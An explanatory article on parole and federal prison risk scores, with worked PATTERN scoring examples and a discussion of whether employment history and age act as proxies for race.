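# Employment history and age as proxy features in parole risk models

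## How a parole risk score is built and what it decides

Parole is the release of a prisoner before the end of a sentence, under supervision and on conditions. A parole board usually makes the decision, and a person who breaks the conditions can be sent back to prison. Many boards consult a risk score, an estimate, based on the records of people released earlier, of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Most tools measure reoffending, or recidivism, as a new arrest within a fixed period after release.

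The scores usually leave out race, which is a protected characteristic (a trait on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment). But they include facts such as work history, age and age at first arrest, which are unevenly spread across racial and income groups. A proxy feature is a model input that carries information about a protected characteristic the model does not use directly. Employment and age are contrasting test cases because race affects a person's chances of work but not their age.

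### From the Illinois tables to current tools

The method is about a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess sorted the men by 21 facts in their files and compared each subgroup's rate of parole violation with the average for all the men. A man earned one point for every fact that placed him in a subgroup with a below-average violation rate. The violation rate was 1.5 per cent among men with 16 or more points and 76 per cent among those with two to four. The facts included a man's work record, his age at parole, his father's nationality and his own "social type", with labels such as hobo and ne'er-do-well. Illinois began using tables of this kind in the 1930s.

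Every point in Burgess's score had the same value. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, in *500 Criminal Careers* (1930), instead weighted each factor, including work habits before prison, by how strongly it was associated with failure. In the 1970s the federal parole board adopted the Salient Factor Score, a short list of items that staff could fill in from a prisoner's file. Its early versions gave credit for recent steady employment. Later questionnaires added questions about companions, attitudes and other circumstances that a treatment programme might change.

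Several of those questionnaires are still in use. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised has 54 items on criminal history, education and employment, finances, family, companions, drug use and attitudes. COMPAS, a commercial product, uses current age, age at first arrest, criminal record, and education and work. The Ohio Risk Assessment System is a family of interview-based tools that also cover jobs and schooling. For sex offenders, many boards use Static-99R, whose ten items include age at release but not employment. Some states built their own tools, including Texas, where the parole board's instrument includes employment history, age at first commitment to a correctional facility, current age and conduct in prison.

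Parole boards differ more in how they use the score than in the inputs behind it. In New York the COMPAS result is advisory. Board members weigh it with the interview and the rest of the file, and must give reasons if they depart from it to refuse release. The Texas board uses its score as a guideline, combining it with the seriousness of the offence into a rating from 1 to 7, but members may still vote the other way. In Louisiana, a prisoner whose score is not low cannot get a parole hearing. An error of a few points can therefore prevent a hearing in Louisiana, while the New York board can still give more weight to other evidence.

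### A published scale

Some tools are trade secrets, which makes it hard to trace how facts about a prisoner become a score, but the US federal prison system's tool has a public scoring guide that lists every item, point value and cut-off. The tool, called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), is not a parole tool, since Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onwards. However, it is built the same way as a parole score and uses the same kinds of facts. The First Step Act of 2018 required the government to create a risk assessment system, and prison staff use the result to set time credits, which move a person sooner to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house.

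The developers of the First Step Act risk assessment tool began with the records of people who left federal prison between the fiscal years 2009 and 2015. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), they fitted their models to the releases up to 2013 and tested them on those from 2014 and 2015, since a model tends to look more accurate on the cases used to fit it. They chose the inputs by boosted regression, which builds a prediction in small steps, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. They produced separate scales for general and violent recidivism, each with a version for men and a version for women. Each scale adds up points for a person's answers and uses cut-offs to place the total in one of four risk categories: minimum, low, medium or high.

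The table shows the general scale for men and applies it to two invented men who differ only in age. The scale comes from the scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Both men have four to six criminal history points (federal courts also use this tally of earlier sentences), a high school degree and no recorded drug problem.

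| Item | Possible points | Man of 24 | Man of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current age | 0 (over 60) to 35 (under 26) | 35 | 14 |
| Criminal history points | 0 (0–1 points) to 40 (13 or more) | 16 | 16 |
| History of escapes | 0 to 9 | 0 | 0 |
| History of violence | 0 to 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Current violent offence | 0 or 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sex offence conviction | 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prison incident reports (three items) | 0 to 9 | 0 | 0 |
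| Refusal to pay restitution or family support | 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Education | 0 to −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Drug programme status | 0 to −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Programmes completed | 0 to −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Work programmes completed | 0 to −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | −22 to 109 | **43** | **22** |

On the general scale, totals up to 5 are minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and 55 or more high. The younger man is therefore medium risk and the older man low. On the violent scale they total 21 and 9, both in the low band. The prison system uses the higher of a person's two categories, so the 24-year-old is classified as medium risk because of his general score.

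PATTERN sums the points for each item, so being under 26 adds 35 points regardless of the rest of the record. Only criminal history can add more points than age. PATTERN has no item for employment before prison. The closest item is for work programmes, which covers vocational courses and jobs in the federal prison industries, and it can change a man's total by at most two points.

Federal prisoners whose offences do not disqualify them earn ten days of credit for every 30 days they take part in programmes. Those at minimum or low risk whose risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments earn 15 days, which comes to roughly 180 days over a full year instead of 120. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, people at medium or high risk must petition the warden before their credits count towards leaving prison. The Bureau of Justice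 Statistics counted 143,291 federal prisoners with a PATTERN assessment at the end of 2023. About 54 per cent were at minimum or low risk, 19 per cent at medium and 26 per cent at high.

Sex is also a protected characteristic, and PATTERN uses it openly, scoring women and men on separate scales. A 24-year-old woman with the same record as the man would total 31 on the women's general scale, where low risk runs from 8 to 38, so she would be rated low risk and he medium. According to GAO, the justification is that risk factors differ between women and men. PATTERN has no separate scales for race, although racial groups in federal prison differ in their age profiles and therefore, on average, in their points for age.

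### What a prisoner can change

Designers of these tools distinguish static factors, which a prisoner cannot change (such as age at first arrest), from dynamic factors, which can change (such as completed programmes). GAO counts four static and eleven dynamic factors in PATTERN.

Current age is hard to classify as either static or dynamic. GAO lists it as static because a prisoner can do nothing about it, while Texas lists current age as dynamic and employment history as static. Men's general scores fell by an average of 7.5 points between their first and last assessments, and the National Institute of Justice attributed 2.4 of those points, or 32 per cent, to the age item alone. When the 24-year-old man turns 26, his points for age will drop from 35 to 28, and if nothing else about him changes, his total will fall to 36 and he will become low risk.

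He could reach the low category sooner by completing programmes. One would bring his score to 40, which is still medium by one point, and a second would bring it to 37. But this depends on the prison giving him access to programmes that count. Only ten programmes and one other activity lower the score, and when GAO read the case files of 16 prisoners, it found that ten had spent more than two years on a waiting list for at least one programme.

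### How well the score predicts

Judging any such score starts with the base rate, the share of a group that is rearrested. Among the 35,136 men in the National Institute of Justice review, all released in fiscal year 2019, the base rate for general recidivism was 28.5 per cent after one year and 46.8 per cent after three. Among women, the three-year rate was 31.4 per cent. A base rate means little unless it is quoted with the group, definition of recidivism and length of follow-up it applies to.

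Reoffending rose with each risk category. Within three years, 9.6 per cent of minimum-risk men had reoffended by the review's measure, compared with 31.4 per cent at low risk, 58.9 per cent at medium and 77.5 per cent at high. These rates describe groups, and about four in ten men in the medium category, which includes the man of 24, had no new arrest or return to prison in that time. Of all the men who stayed clear for three years, 29 per cent had been rated medium or high risk, a share called the false positive rate.

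The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen man who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The men's general scale had an AUC of 0.775 at the last assessment before release, which the review classes as strong. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding ten points to everyone's total would leave it unchanged but would move thousands of men into medium or high risk, so a good AUC cannot show that a cut-off is in the right place. Officials choose the cut-offs, and the attorney general changed those for both general scales in April 2022.

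The weights have also changed. After public comment on the first version, the Department of Justice dropped age at first arrest and voluntary surrender (whether a person reported to prison unescorted) because it believed that both widened racial disparities. Reviewers then found coding errors in the data used for the next version. The National Institute of Justice reported that provisional weights, re-estimated on corrected data, put 10.9 per cent of the men in custody in November 2020 in a different risk category. Software now does the scoring, which staff used to do by hand. For more than 20 per cent of prisoners, the category staff had recorded did not match the one a computer produced from the same rules.

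The current PATTERN scale, version 1.3, dates from 2022. The First Step Act calls for a review every year, but GAO reported in January 2026 that the latest one was dated August 2024, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*, the official list of such documents, had nothing newer. The Bureau's *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives*, a policy issued in May 2026, keeps PATTERN in force.

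### What an arrest measures

All of these accuracy figures depend on what PATTERN's general scale predicts, which is any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release. An arrest counts even if it doesn't lead to a conviction, but traffic arrests are excluded unless they are for drink-driving.

An arrest is evidence of what a person did, but also of where police were and whom they chose to stop. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence after release, and that police arrest half of the offenders in the first and three quarters in the second. The recorded reoffending rates will be 20 and 30 per cent. A model trained on those records will assign 50 per cent more risk to living in the second neighbourhood, or to any fact that goes with living there. Testing the scores against the same arrest records will not reveal the error. Uneven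 policing can also distort the criminal history used to calculate the score, because earlier arrests lead to the convictions in it.

The size of the effect in PATTERN is unknown. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges the concern about both the outcome and inputs such as criminal history. In September 2023 the prison system began work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on reconviction, which the institute thinks could reduce some of the overprediction it found for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones. As of January 2026, according to GAO, it was still too soon to tell whether the data could be collected and used. Using convictions would exclude arrests that did not lead to one, but it would still miss offences that police never recorded, and it would add the decisions of prosecutors and courts to those of the police. The institute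 thinks it is often difficult, and sometimes impossible, to tell whether a difference between groups in such data is genuine or a product of systemic bias.

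## What makes a feature a proxy for race

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reports that the risk tools commonly used in American criminal justice all exclude race, and that many also exclude employment and education. Critics object to employment because they regard it as a proxy for race. They may mean any of four things by "proxy", and a feature can be a proxy in one sense but not in another.

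### Four meanings of "proxy"

In the loosest sense, a feature is a proxy for race if it is correlated with race, meaning it is more common in one racial group than in others. Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that almost everything about a person qualifies to some extent. The strength of a correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with a protected trait in the state of Georgia as a whole but a strong one in Atlanta. Similarly, employment might be correlated with race among prisoners in one state but not in another. Current age is correlated with race in federal prisons.

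In a stricter sense, a feature is a proxy for race if someone could work out a person's race from it, either alone or combined with other features. A slight correlation is little help in guessing, but facts that reveal almost nothing separately can reveal a lot together. In one of Tschantz's examples, knowing that a family speaks Portuguese at home is little help in judging whether someone is an immigrant until one also knows whether the home is in Lisbon or Chicago. Similarly, work history, neighbourhood and arrest record together may identify a prisoner's race much more reliably than any one of them alone.

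A feature can also be called a proxy for race if a model gives it more weight than it would with race included. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information. Its algorithm finds that members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease make more claims. If the insurer could use the genetic test itself, group membership would probably add nothing, so all of its weight comes from the missing information. By contrast, a test for the sickle-cell gene variant is correlated with race, but adding race to a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia would hardly change the test's weight.

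Finally, a feature may be a proxy because race helps to cause it. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) describes two ways race can affect income. Employers may discriminate, or race may lead to worse schooling, which leads to lower pay. Race can affect employment in the same ways. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to lie downstream of the protected trait in a causal diagram. Tschantz objects that some obvious proxies are not downstream of the trait they stand in for. For example, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs might prefer applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both that willingness and low medical costs, and neither causes the other.

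Employment can be a proxy in all four senses. Current age can be a proxy in only three of them. It can be correlated with race, help to predict race and have an inflated weight, but race does not affect when a person was born. The age profiles of racial groups in prison differ for other reasons, such as birth rates, migration and the ages at which courts send people to prison.

The causal meaning requires an account of when race causes something like unemployment. On a common understanding, race caused a man's unemployment if he would have had a job had only his race been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) says this idea is hard to make both precise and plausible. It is easy to imagine changing the name on a job application, but a man who had been white from birth might also have gone to a different school, lived in a different neighbourhood and had a different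 police record. The same problem affects counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's score would have been the same had their race been different.

### How leaving race out changes a weight

The inflation of a weight is the easiest of the four to measure. Suppose that the risk of rearrest follows a simple rule:

risk = a + b × U + c × G

Here U is 1 for a person who was unemployed before prison and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 for a member of group B and 0 otherwise. a is the starting risk, b is the weight on unemployment and c is the weight on group membership.

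Now the designer deletes G. If unemployment is more common in group B, then U still carries some information about G, and the best straight-line guess of G from U is d + s × U. The slope, s, is the share of unemployed people who belong to group B minus the share of employed people who do. Putting the guess in place of G gives:

risk ≈ (a + c × d) + (b + c × s) × U

The weight on unemployment has changed from b to b + c × s. In words:

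weight without race = true weight + race weight × slope of race on the feature

The added part, c × s, is the proxy effect. Statisticians call this change omitted-variable bias.

An invented example shows how large the proxy effect might be. Of 2,000 people leaving prison, half are in group B. Each person's risk of rearrest is 0.30, plus 0.10 if they were unemployed before prison, plus 0.10 if they are in group B. In group B, 60 per cent were unemployed, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Group B therefore makes up 600 of the 900 unemployed people (66.7 per cent) and 400 of the 1,100 employed people (36.4 per cent), a difference of 30.3 percentage points. A model that leaves out group membership would give unemployment a weight of 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.303, or about 0.130, of which 0.030 is the proxy effect.

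| | People | Risk | Score without group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, unemployed | 600 | 0.50 | 0.467 |
| Group B, employed | 400 | 0.40 | 0.336 |
| Others, unemployed | 300 | 0.40 | 0.467 |
| Others, employed | 700 | 0.30 | 0.336 |

The extra 0.030 applies to every unemployed person, including the 300 outside group B, but it affects twice as many people in group B. The average score is 0.415 in group B and 0.375 among the others, a gap of 0.039 before rounding. If the weight on unemployment had stayed at 0.10, the gap would have been 0.030, so the proxy effect accounts for a little under a quarter of it. The rest would remain after correcting the inflated weight, because unemployment predicts rearrest within each group and is more common in group B.

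The proxy effect disappears if either of its factors is zero. For example, if group membership added nothing to the risk, unemployment would keep its weight of 0.10, even though it would still be twice as common in group B.

The formula applies whether or not race causes the feature. Suppose the feature is being under 30 instead of being unemployed, its true weight is still 0.10, and 50 per cent of group B and 40 per cent of the others are under 30. The slope is then 0.101 and the proxy effect is 0.010. The weight on age is also inflated, but only a third as much as the weight on unemployment, because the groups differ less in age than in employment.

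Real scores have many inputs, so the relevant slope is the one that remains when the other inputs are held fixed. Adding a person's neighbourhood to the model could shrink the proxy effect of employment history, because neighbourhood would supply some of the information about race instead. A feature's proxy effect therefore depends on the model and the population.

The formula also suggests a test in which an auditor fits the model twice, with and without race, and compares the weights. Tschantz traces the idea at least as far back as a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, and warns that it can mislead when a designer uses other fitting methods. One such method, ridge regression, spreads weight across inputs that carry the same information. If two inputs predict the outcome equally well, each gets a weight of 1 when it is used alone and 0.5 when the other is present. Either input will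 look like a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor starts with, and the auditor can tell which is the proxy only from knowledge of the subject.

### What the group term stands for

The 0.10 for group B is the difference in recorded rearrests that remains after the model accounts for unemployment, not a measure of a trait of the people in the group. Part of it may come from uneven policing, which can make the term positive even if both groups offend at the same rate. Another part may come from disadvantages the model has no data on, such as unstable housing or untreated illness. If the designers could measure all of this and add it to the model, the group term would shrink and might reach zero. In that sense, race in this example is itself a proxy for circumstances that nobody recorded.

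The weight on unemployment is "true" only in the sense that it comes from a model that also includes racial group. It may still contain the effect of an addiction that made a man lose his job and later led to his arrest, so it does not show how much a job would reduce anyone's risk.

### From proxy to proxy discrimination

A feature can be closely tied to race and do no harm if the score ignores it. Tschantz therefore separates whether something is a proxy from whether a score discriminates through it. The paper's running example is an actuary who works for a parole board. Four of the seven elements in the paper's taxonomy are relationships between two things, such as a feature and race, and the other three concern whether one relationship causes another. The invented employment example contains all seven, at least in part.

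| Element | Meaning | Unemployment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature can recreate race | Guessing "group B" for the unemployed and "other" for the employed is right 65% of the time, against 50% by chance |
| Proxy use | The feature affects the score | It adds 0.130 |
| Target unused | The score does not use race itself | Group is left out |
| Bottom-line impact | Scores differ by race | Averages of 0.415 and 0.375 |
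| Consequential use | Using the feature produces that difference | Without it, everyone would score 0.395 |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because it can recreate race | True of 0.030 of the 0.130 |
| Substitution | Leaving race out makes the model use the feature | The weight rises from 0.10 to 0.130 |

The last two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. An algorithm that uses every input correlated with the outcome might use employment because of its link with race. It would still use employment if race were available, so there is no substitution. In the opposite case, race and some costly test are unrelated to each other, but either would predict the outcome accurately enough. An algorithm that uses the test only because race is forbidden is substituting, although the test provides no information about race.

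Writers on proxy discrimination disagree about which elements it requires. Prince and Schwarcz treat capacity-induced use as the defining element, but their definition has been read in two ways. In the wording that Tschantz quotes, the feature's usefulness must derive "at least in part" from its link with the protected group. Employment in the example would qualify, because of the 0.030 that comes from that link. Hellman reads the definition as requiring that the feature predict the outcome only because of that link. Employment would then fail, because it still adds 0.10 when group is in the model. Hellman thinks this strict version excludes too much. A borrower's zip code still predicts loan repayment after one controls for race, because it also reflects wealth and income, yet many people would call it a proxy for race.

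According to Tschantz, no set of elements is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, but the charge becomes more justified as more elements hold and as each becomes stronger. This account doesn't tell a parole board which inputs to drop. Capacity in particular is so common that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and call almost any feature a proxy. Tschantz largely accepts this limitation and concludes that the term is useful for naming a cluster of concerns but is not enough on its own to determine which features to prohibit.

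Hellman thinks better statistics would not settle whether employment is a proxy for race, because people who ask this usually want to know whether a decision based on employment should be treated like one based on race. If so, US law would require a much stronger justification for it. The answer depends partly on what discrimination is. One view defines it by the decision-maker's reasons. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, 97.7 per cent of whom were men at the time. It asked whether the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women or in spite of it. By that standard, employment is not a proxy for race if it is included in a parole tool only because it predicts rearrest.

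Hellman prefers a second view, under which a feature can be a proxy for race only if it is causally connected to race. Employment can meet this condition, since race is among the causes of unemployment. Current age seems to have no causal connection to race along any pathway, so it would not be a proxy even where it has an inflated weight. Whether a feature is a proxy also depends on why the law protects race. Hellman thinks the law does this because treating people differently by race tends to demean them, so employment would count as a proxy only if penalising people for unemployment carried a similar message. Hellman acknowledges that both parts of this view are contested.

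### Why bias can survive the removal of race

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that deleting race from the data, as designers often do to prevent racial bias, tends to fail. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson uses a toy program that labels people as good or bad with computers. It gives each new person the majority label among the five people closest in age whose abilities are already known. If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, the program will label a new older person as bad with them. The program contains no rule about older people, and its bias comes from applying a neutral procedure to data that contains a social pattern.

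A program that sorts people by age will sort them in much the same way if it instead uses their trust in Fox News, whose typical viewer is in their sixties. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem. If an algorithm built to find the best available predictors cannot use race, it will use the next best predictor, which will often be correlated with race.

Deleting the proxies as well creates a dilemma, which Johnson illustrates with hiring in philosophy. A committee that removes names from applications and judges candidates by their publications will still disadvantage women, who make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty but write only 14 to 16 per cent of published papers. If it ignores publications, it loses evidence about who is good at the job. A parole board faces the same choice about employment. In the invented example, leaving out employment would give all 2,000 people the same score,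 0.395, so the score could not rank them.

How much bias remains depends on how well the remaining inputs predict race. If the score in the example used group membership directly, the average gap between the groups would be 0.130. Without it, the gap is 0.039, so a single weak proxy reproduces about 30 per cent of the original difference. Johnson's conclusion that the effects will be similar is therefore too strong for this model, though it is more plausible for a questionnaire with dozens of items that together identify race.

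Johnson notes that the standards by which people judge accuracy come from the same unequal society as the data. For a parole score, accuracy means agreement with arrest records. If employment predicts arrest partly because police watch poor neighbourhoods more closely, removing employment from the score could lower its measured accuracy without making it worse at predicting crime. Johnson also accepts that the Proxy Problem may be an argument against colour-blindness itself, since a designer could include race openly to offset the effect of its proxies.

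A further objection is that proxies in Johnson's sense are everywhere, including where they are harmless. A program that recognises dogs, for example, uses pixels as proxies for shapes. According to Hellman, Johnson's later work gives a narrower account, in which a feature is a proxy for race when acts of racial discrimination started the causal chain that explains why the feature picks out the people it does. The feature need not currently correlate with race. Employment history would qualify where discrimination explains who was out of work, but current age would not.

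Hellman has two criticisms of Johnson's account. First, it doesn't count membership in a Facebook support group for a genetic disease as a proxy, since people with the disease might join one even in a society that had never mistreated them. Second, Johnson identifies proxies partly by asking which cases feel morally dubious, so the account may track which uses are wrong, although Johnson presents it as a description of what proxies are.

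### Whether race can be separated from its proxies

The omitted-variable formula treats race and employment as separate facts about a person, each with its own weight. The philosopher Lily Hu rejects this separation for at least some features. In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) asks when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. Usually, people answer this by identifying the causal effects of race and sorting them into kinds. In an earlier talk with the same title, Hu (2022) argued that this approach fails from the start because it avoids the question of what race is.

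Hu's own answer is a form of social constructivism, the view that societies create racial categories by the way they treat people. In a passage that Hellman quotes, Hu writes that some of the correlations an algorithm finds "disclose social facts that define the category 'Black'". On this view, acting on those facts is acting on race. If exclusion from steady work is one of them, a score that adds 0.130 for unemployment is acting on race with the whole 0.130, so it makes no sense to divide that weight into a true weight of 0.10 and a proxy effect of 0.030.

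American legal history gives the argument some support. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, recounts the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who had served in the US military. The law at the time granted citizenship only to white immigrants and those of African birth or descent. In 1920 an Oregon district court ruled that Thind was entitled to citizenship, and the federal government appealed. The appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was not. The courts were using caste, ancestry and birthplace to decide Thind's race. The article uses the case to criticize statistical methods meant to remove proxy effects from a model's inputs, because they assume that race can be isolated from the features officials have used to assign people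 to races.

Hellman points out that Hu's view depends on a theory of race that many philosophers do not share. The view also requires a way to tell which correlates of race are part of race and which only accompany it. Current age seems only to accompany it, since people in every racial group pass through the same ages. Employment is harder to classify. In the invented example, a third of the unemployed are outside group B, and the score treats them exactly like those in group B. A constructivist can reply that a decision based on race may also harm people of other races, but would still have to explain why unemployment is part of race and, say, poor health is not.

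Hellman suggests that in many cases nobody has to settle whether a feature is a proxy for a trait or a part of it. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the law should treat the refusal as disability discrimination either way. The same would hold for employment and race if employment met Hellman's conditions for a proxy. But Hellman concedes that some features could be part of race on Hu's theory and still fail those conditions, and for them the dispute about what race is would remain.

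## Employment history as an input

For most of the 1970s, the federal parole board gave prisoners a point on its Salient Factor Score if they had at least six months of verified employment or full-time schooling during their last two years in the community. Hoffman and Beck (1974), two researchers at the board, published the rule in *Parole Decision-Making*, their account of how they built the score.

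### How disadvantage becomes points

The jobs a person can get depend on schooling and on which employers are nearby. Calvin Alexander, a Louisiana prisoner whose case ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025, left school in the fourth grade in the early 1960s. His family lived in segregated Mississippi and needed his help to get by. He never learned to read or write, which rules out many of the jobs that leave a payroll record.

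The next obstacle is the employer's decision. The sociologist Devah Pager studied it in *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), an experiment in which two pairs of young men, one pair Black and one pair white, applied for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The men in each pair had matching qualifications and took turns reporting a drug felony conviction and 18 months in prison. Employers called back 34 per cent of the white applicants without a record and 17 per cent of those with one. For the Black applicants, the figures were 14 and 5 per cent.

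These figures measure callbacks rather than job offers, and they come from one city in 2001. The evidence for the effect of a criminal record is stronger than the evidence for the effect of race, because both men in a pair applied to the same employer, while the Black and white pairs applied to different ones. Even so, the racial gap is wide, and it appears among applicants whom Pager had given equal schooling and experience, which also differ between Black and white applicants in real life.

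Earlier imprisonment damages a work record by interrupting whatever job a person had and making the next one harder to find. How much this affects the risk score depends on how the employment item is worded. The federal item covered a person's last two years in the community, so it excluded months in prison but included months of failed job-hunting after an earlier release. Hoffman and Beck also tested the length of the longest job a person had ever held, which a prison term can directly cut short, but they left it out because it overlapped heavily with recent employment.

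The scoring rule can miss work that a person did. The federal item required verified employment, so a man who spent two years doing building work for cash could lose the point if no employer would vouch for him. A woman who looked after a sick parent would also lose it, as would someone too disabled to work. All of them would get the same zero as a person who had never looked for a job. The rule made an exception for full-time students.

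By 1981 the score ran from 0 to 11, and the US Parole Commission, formerly the parole board, sorted the totals into four bands. *The Sentencing Options of Federal District Judges* (1981), a Federal Judicial Center guide for new judges, reproduces the table that set a customary prison term for each band. An adult who had committed one or two robberies would serve 36 to 48 months with a score of 8 and 24 to 36 months with a score of 9. Proof of six months' work could therefore shorten the customary term by about a year if it raised the score from 8 to 9. Moving from 7 to 8 made no difference, since both scores fell in the same band. Examiners could depart from the table if they gave written reasons.

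A longer term also means more time out of work, which weakens the person's employment record for the next assessment if they return to prison.

### Whether the person scoring adds bias

The federal item needed little judgement, but many current tools rely on an interview, and an interviewer might score the same work history more harshly for a Black client than for a white one. The best test of this comes from probation, a sentence served in the community instead of in prison. Nebraska's probation officers use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a later version of the Level of Service Inventory–Revised. It covers eight areas of a person's life, one of which combines education and employment.

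Jimenez, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and Application of the LS/CMI in Nebraska Probation*, examined the scores of 19,344 people on probation between 2007 and 2013. They counted anyone who was Hispanic or not white as a minority, 23 per cent of the sample. Minorities averaged 19.0 points on the 42-point scale and everyone else 17.5. Minorities scored higher in seven of the eight areas, all except alcohol and drugs. The widest gap was in education and employment, where minority status accounted for 2.8 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with less than 1 per cent in each of the other areas. Jimenez and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such a small difference. The area also combines schooling with jobs, so its scores do not show how much of the gap is due to employment.

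The total score predicted a return to probation or jail about equally well in both groups, with a correlation of 0.21 in each. Jimenez and colleagues also say that minorities did not return at a higher rate, which would make their higher scores look suspicious. But that claim comes from a statistical model that already includes the risk level, so it doesn't compare the two groups' actual return rates.

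To test whether the officers were responsible for the gap, the researchers ran an experiment with 213 of them. Each officer read a nine-page transcript of a real interview with an unemployed 24-year-old facing a drug charge, and then scored him. Half the officers read about a Black man called Tyrone Ferguson and half about a white man called Tanner Fitzgerald, with all other details the same. The researchers also randomly assigned the officers to score him either before or after a day of refresher training.

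| Average score | Black client | White client |
|---|---|---|
| Education and employment, before training | 5.13 | 5.46 |
| Education and employment, after training | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| Total, before training | 23.43 | 24.73 |
| Total, after training | 23.67 | 23.34 |

The client's race made no significant difference to the total score or to the score for any of the eight areas. Training lowered the education and employment score by about two points for the same man with the same history, which is more than the 1.6-point gap between the groups' total scores in the records. The total hardly changed because training raised the scores for family and leisure. Training also increased the officers' disagreement about employment, with the standard deviation of their scores rising from 1.3 points to more than 2.

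This is good evidence against one explanation of the racial gap, at least for these officers and this client. But the officers knew they were doing an exercise and may have taken more care than they would on a busy day. And since they all read about the same unemployed man, the experiment could not detect what makes unemployment more common among Black clients. Jimenez and colleagues think differences in social and economic conditions are the most likely cause of the higher scores, ahead of bias in the questionnaire itself.

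### Work before prison, in prison and on parole

"Employment" can mean three different things in this debate, and the evidence for them is of different kinds.

Most scores count work before prison. Hoffman and Beck tested an item of this kind on 902 people who left federal prisons in the first half of 1970. They counted a release as a success if, within two years, the person had no new sentence of 60 days or more, no return to prison for breaking release conditions and no outstanding warrant for absconding. People with six months of recent work or schooling got a point on the score, and 72.2 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 60.9 per cent (about 265 of 435) of those who did not get the point. On these figures, the item alone is a weak predictor, with an AUC of about 0.56. Of the nine items in the score, only education separated successes from failures less well.

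Parole conditions may also explain part of the difference. They often require a person to work, and Hoffman and Beck counted a return to prison for breaking a condition as a failure. Someone who struggled to find jobs before prison might fail by this measure without committing a new offence.

Work in prison has counted for less in the scores. The Parole Commission concluded from its own studies that behaviour in prison was a poor predictor of success on parole, so the Salient Factor Score used only facts from before the sentence. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Commission kept higher-risk people in prison longer to reduce their opportunities for crime, and did not expect the extra time to change them. From 1979, prisoners could move their release date forward through outstanding work in the prison industries or outstanding progress in a programme, but by no more than two months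 in a two-year term or 17 months in a ten-year one.

Later research was more favourable to prison jobs. In a 1997 study, William Saylor and Gerald Gaes of the Federal Bureau of Prisons followed released prisoners for at least eight years. Men who had worked in the prison industries were 24 per cent less likely to return to federal prison than similar men who had not. The researchers matched the two groups on the facts in their files. But prisoners chose to apply for these jobs and staff chose whom to accept, so the workers may already have been more determined to stay out of trouble.

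Employment during parole cannot be part of a score that a board reads before release, because it hasn't happened yet, but it can count in the assessments that officers make during supervision. Researchers have also tested it more rigorously than other kinds of employment, by randomly offering jobs to some people and comparing them with the rest.

Trials of whether giving people jobs reduces crime have had mixed results. In the 1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration offered minimum-wage jobs to people who had trouble finding work, many of them with criminal records. Christopher Uggen reanalysed the data in *Work as a Turning Point in the Life Course of Criminals* (2000) and found that the offer reduced crime and arrests among people aged 27 or older but not among younger ones. In *More Than a Job* (2012), Cindy Redcross and colleagues found that a New York programme that gave former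 prisoners temporary jobs reduced reoffending over three years, mostly among those who joined within three months of leaving prison. Its effect on employment had faded by the end of the first year, so the drop in reoffending may have come from something other than steady work, such as the support that came with the job. In 2012 the research organisation MDRC reported that temporary jobs had no consistent effect on reoffending in a trial of more than 1,800 men in Chicago, Detroit, Milwaukee and St Paul.

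A job therefore seems to help some people at some times. The 11-point difference in the 1970 data doesn't measure how much it helps, because the difference also reflects whatever kept people out of work. Uggen's result also complicates the design of a score, because giving everyone the same points for employment is wrong for both age groups if work protects people in their thirties but does little for 20-year-olds.

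### Why the federal score dropped employment

The Commission reduced its reliance on facts about a prisoner's life outside crime in two steps. The 1973 score had nine items, including education, employment and a plan to live with a spouse or children after release. A revision that took effect in April 1977 dropped education and living arrangements but kept employment, leaving the seven items that Hoffman and Adelberg (1980) list in *Salient Factor Score*. In December 1980 the Commission proposed removing employment too, so that the score would depend on a person's criminal record, age at the time of the current offence and history of heroin or opiate dependence. This change took effect on 31 August 1981.

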